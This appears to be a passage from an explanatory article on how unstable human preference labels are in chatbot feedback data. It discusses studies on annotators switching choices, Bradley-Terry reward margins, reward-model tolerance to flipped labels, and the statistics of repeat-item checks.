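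Jenke and King think that much of the switching comes from randomness in how people make decisions. In eight experiments, they told participants only how likely each candidate was to be the better one. If A has a three in four chance of being better, the best strategy is to choose A every time. About half of the participants didn't follow this kind of strategy, and many split their votes instead. Jenke and King reject Converse's explanation for major political issues, partly because decades of surveys have found systematic patterns in people's opinions and attempts to change those opinions usually fail. This argument is weaker for chatbot feedback, because a person with firm views on taxes can have no preference between two replies on how to bury a geocache.

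### When an unsteady choice is still useful

An annotator who chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible, but they worry that a figure like 75% can have other causes. Half of the annotators might always choose A while the rest guess, or everyone might choose A under one wording and guess under another. A reward model would learn the same lead in each case. A "no preference" button would help only with the guessing, and the developer would have to try both wordings to discover that the wording had an effect.

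They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Evidence for this is hard to find. In Jenke and King's surveys, about 20% of people switched their choice even when the two candidates differed in all six characteristics, and more switched when the candidates were alike. But choosing between very different candidates isn't necessarily easy, because a person may prefer one candidate's party and the other's experience. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 59% of their slight preferences and 74% (34 of 46) of their stronger ones. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17), and about a quarter of the stronger preferences still changed.

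Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Wu trained a small one on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Which labels were reversed mattered more. Reversing a random 30% changed which reply the model scored higher in about 20% of test pairs, compared with a model trained on the original labels. Reversing the 30% with the smallest difference in reward changed it in 40%. People are probably most likely to construct a preference, or guess, when replies are close. However, Wu reversed every label on these close pairs, whereas annotators who guess would get only about half of them wrong.

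Repeating some questions would show developers where answers are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Twenty repeats are too few to distinguish a weak preference from none. An annotator who leans 75% towards one reply in every pair would match their earlier choice 12.5 times on average, and one who chose at random would match it 10 times. There is about a one-in-four chance that the random chooser would match at least as many, so a strict threshold could exclude the annotator who has a preference.

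Pooling the repeats for each type of question would give a more reliable result, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for 500 independent repeats. The developer could then reword, split or drop the questions that people answer almost at random, without removing anyone from the dataset.
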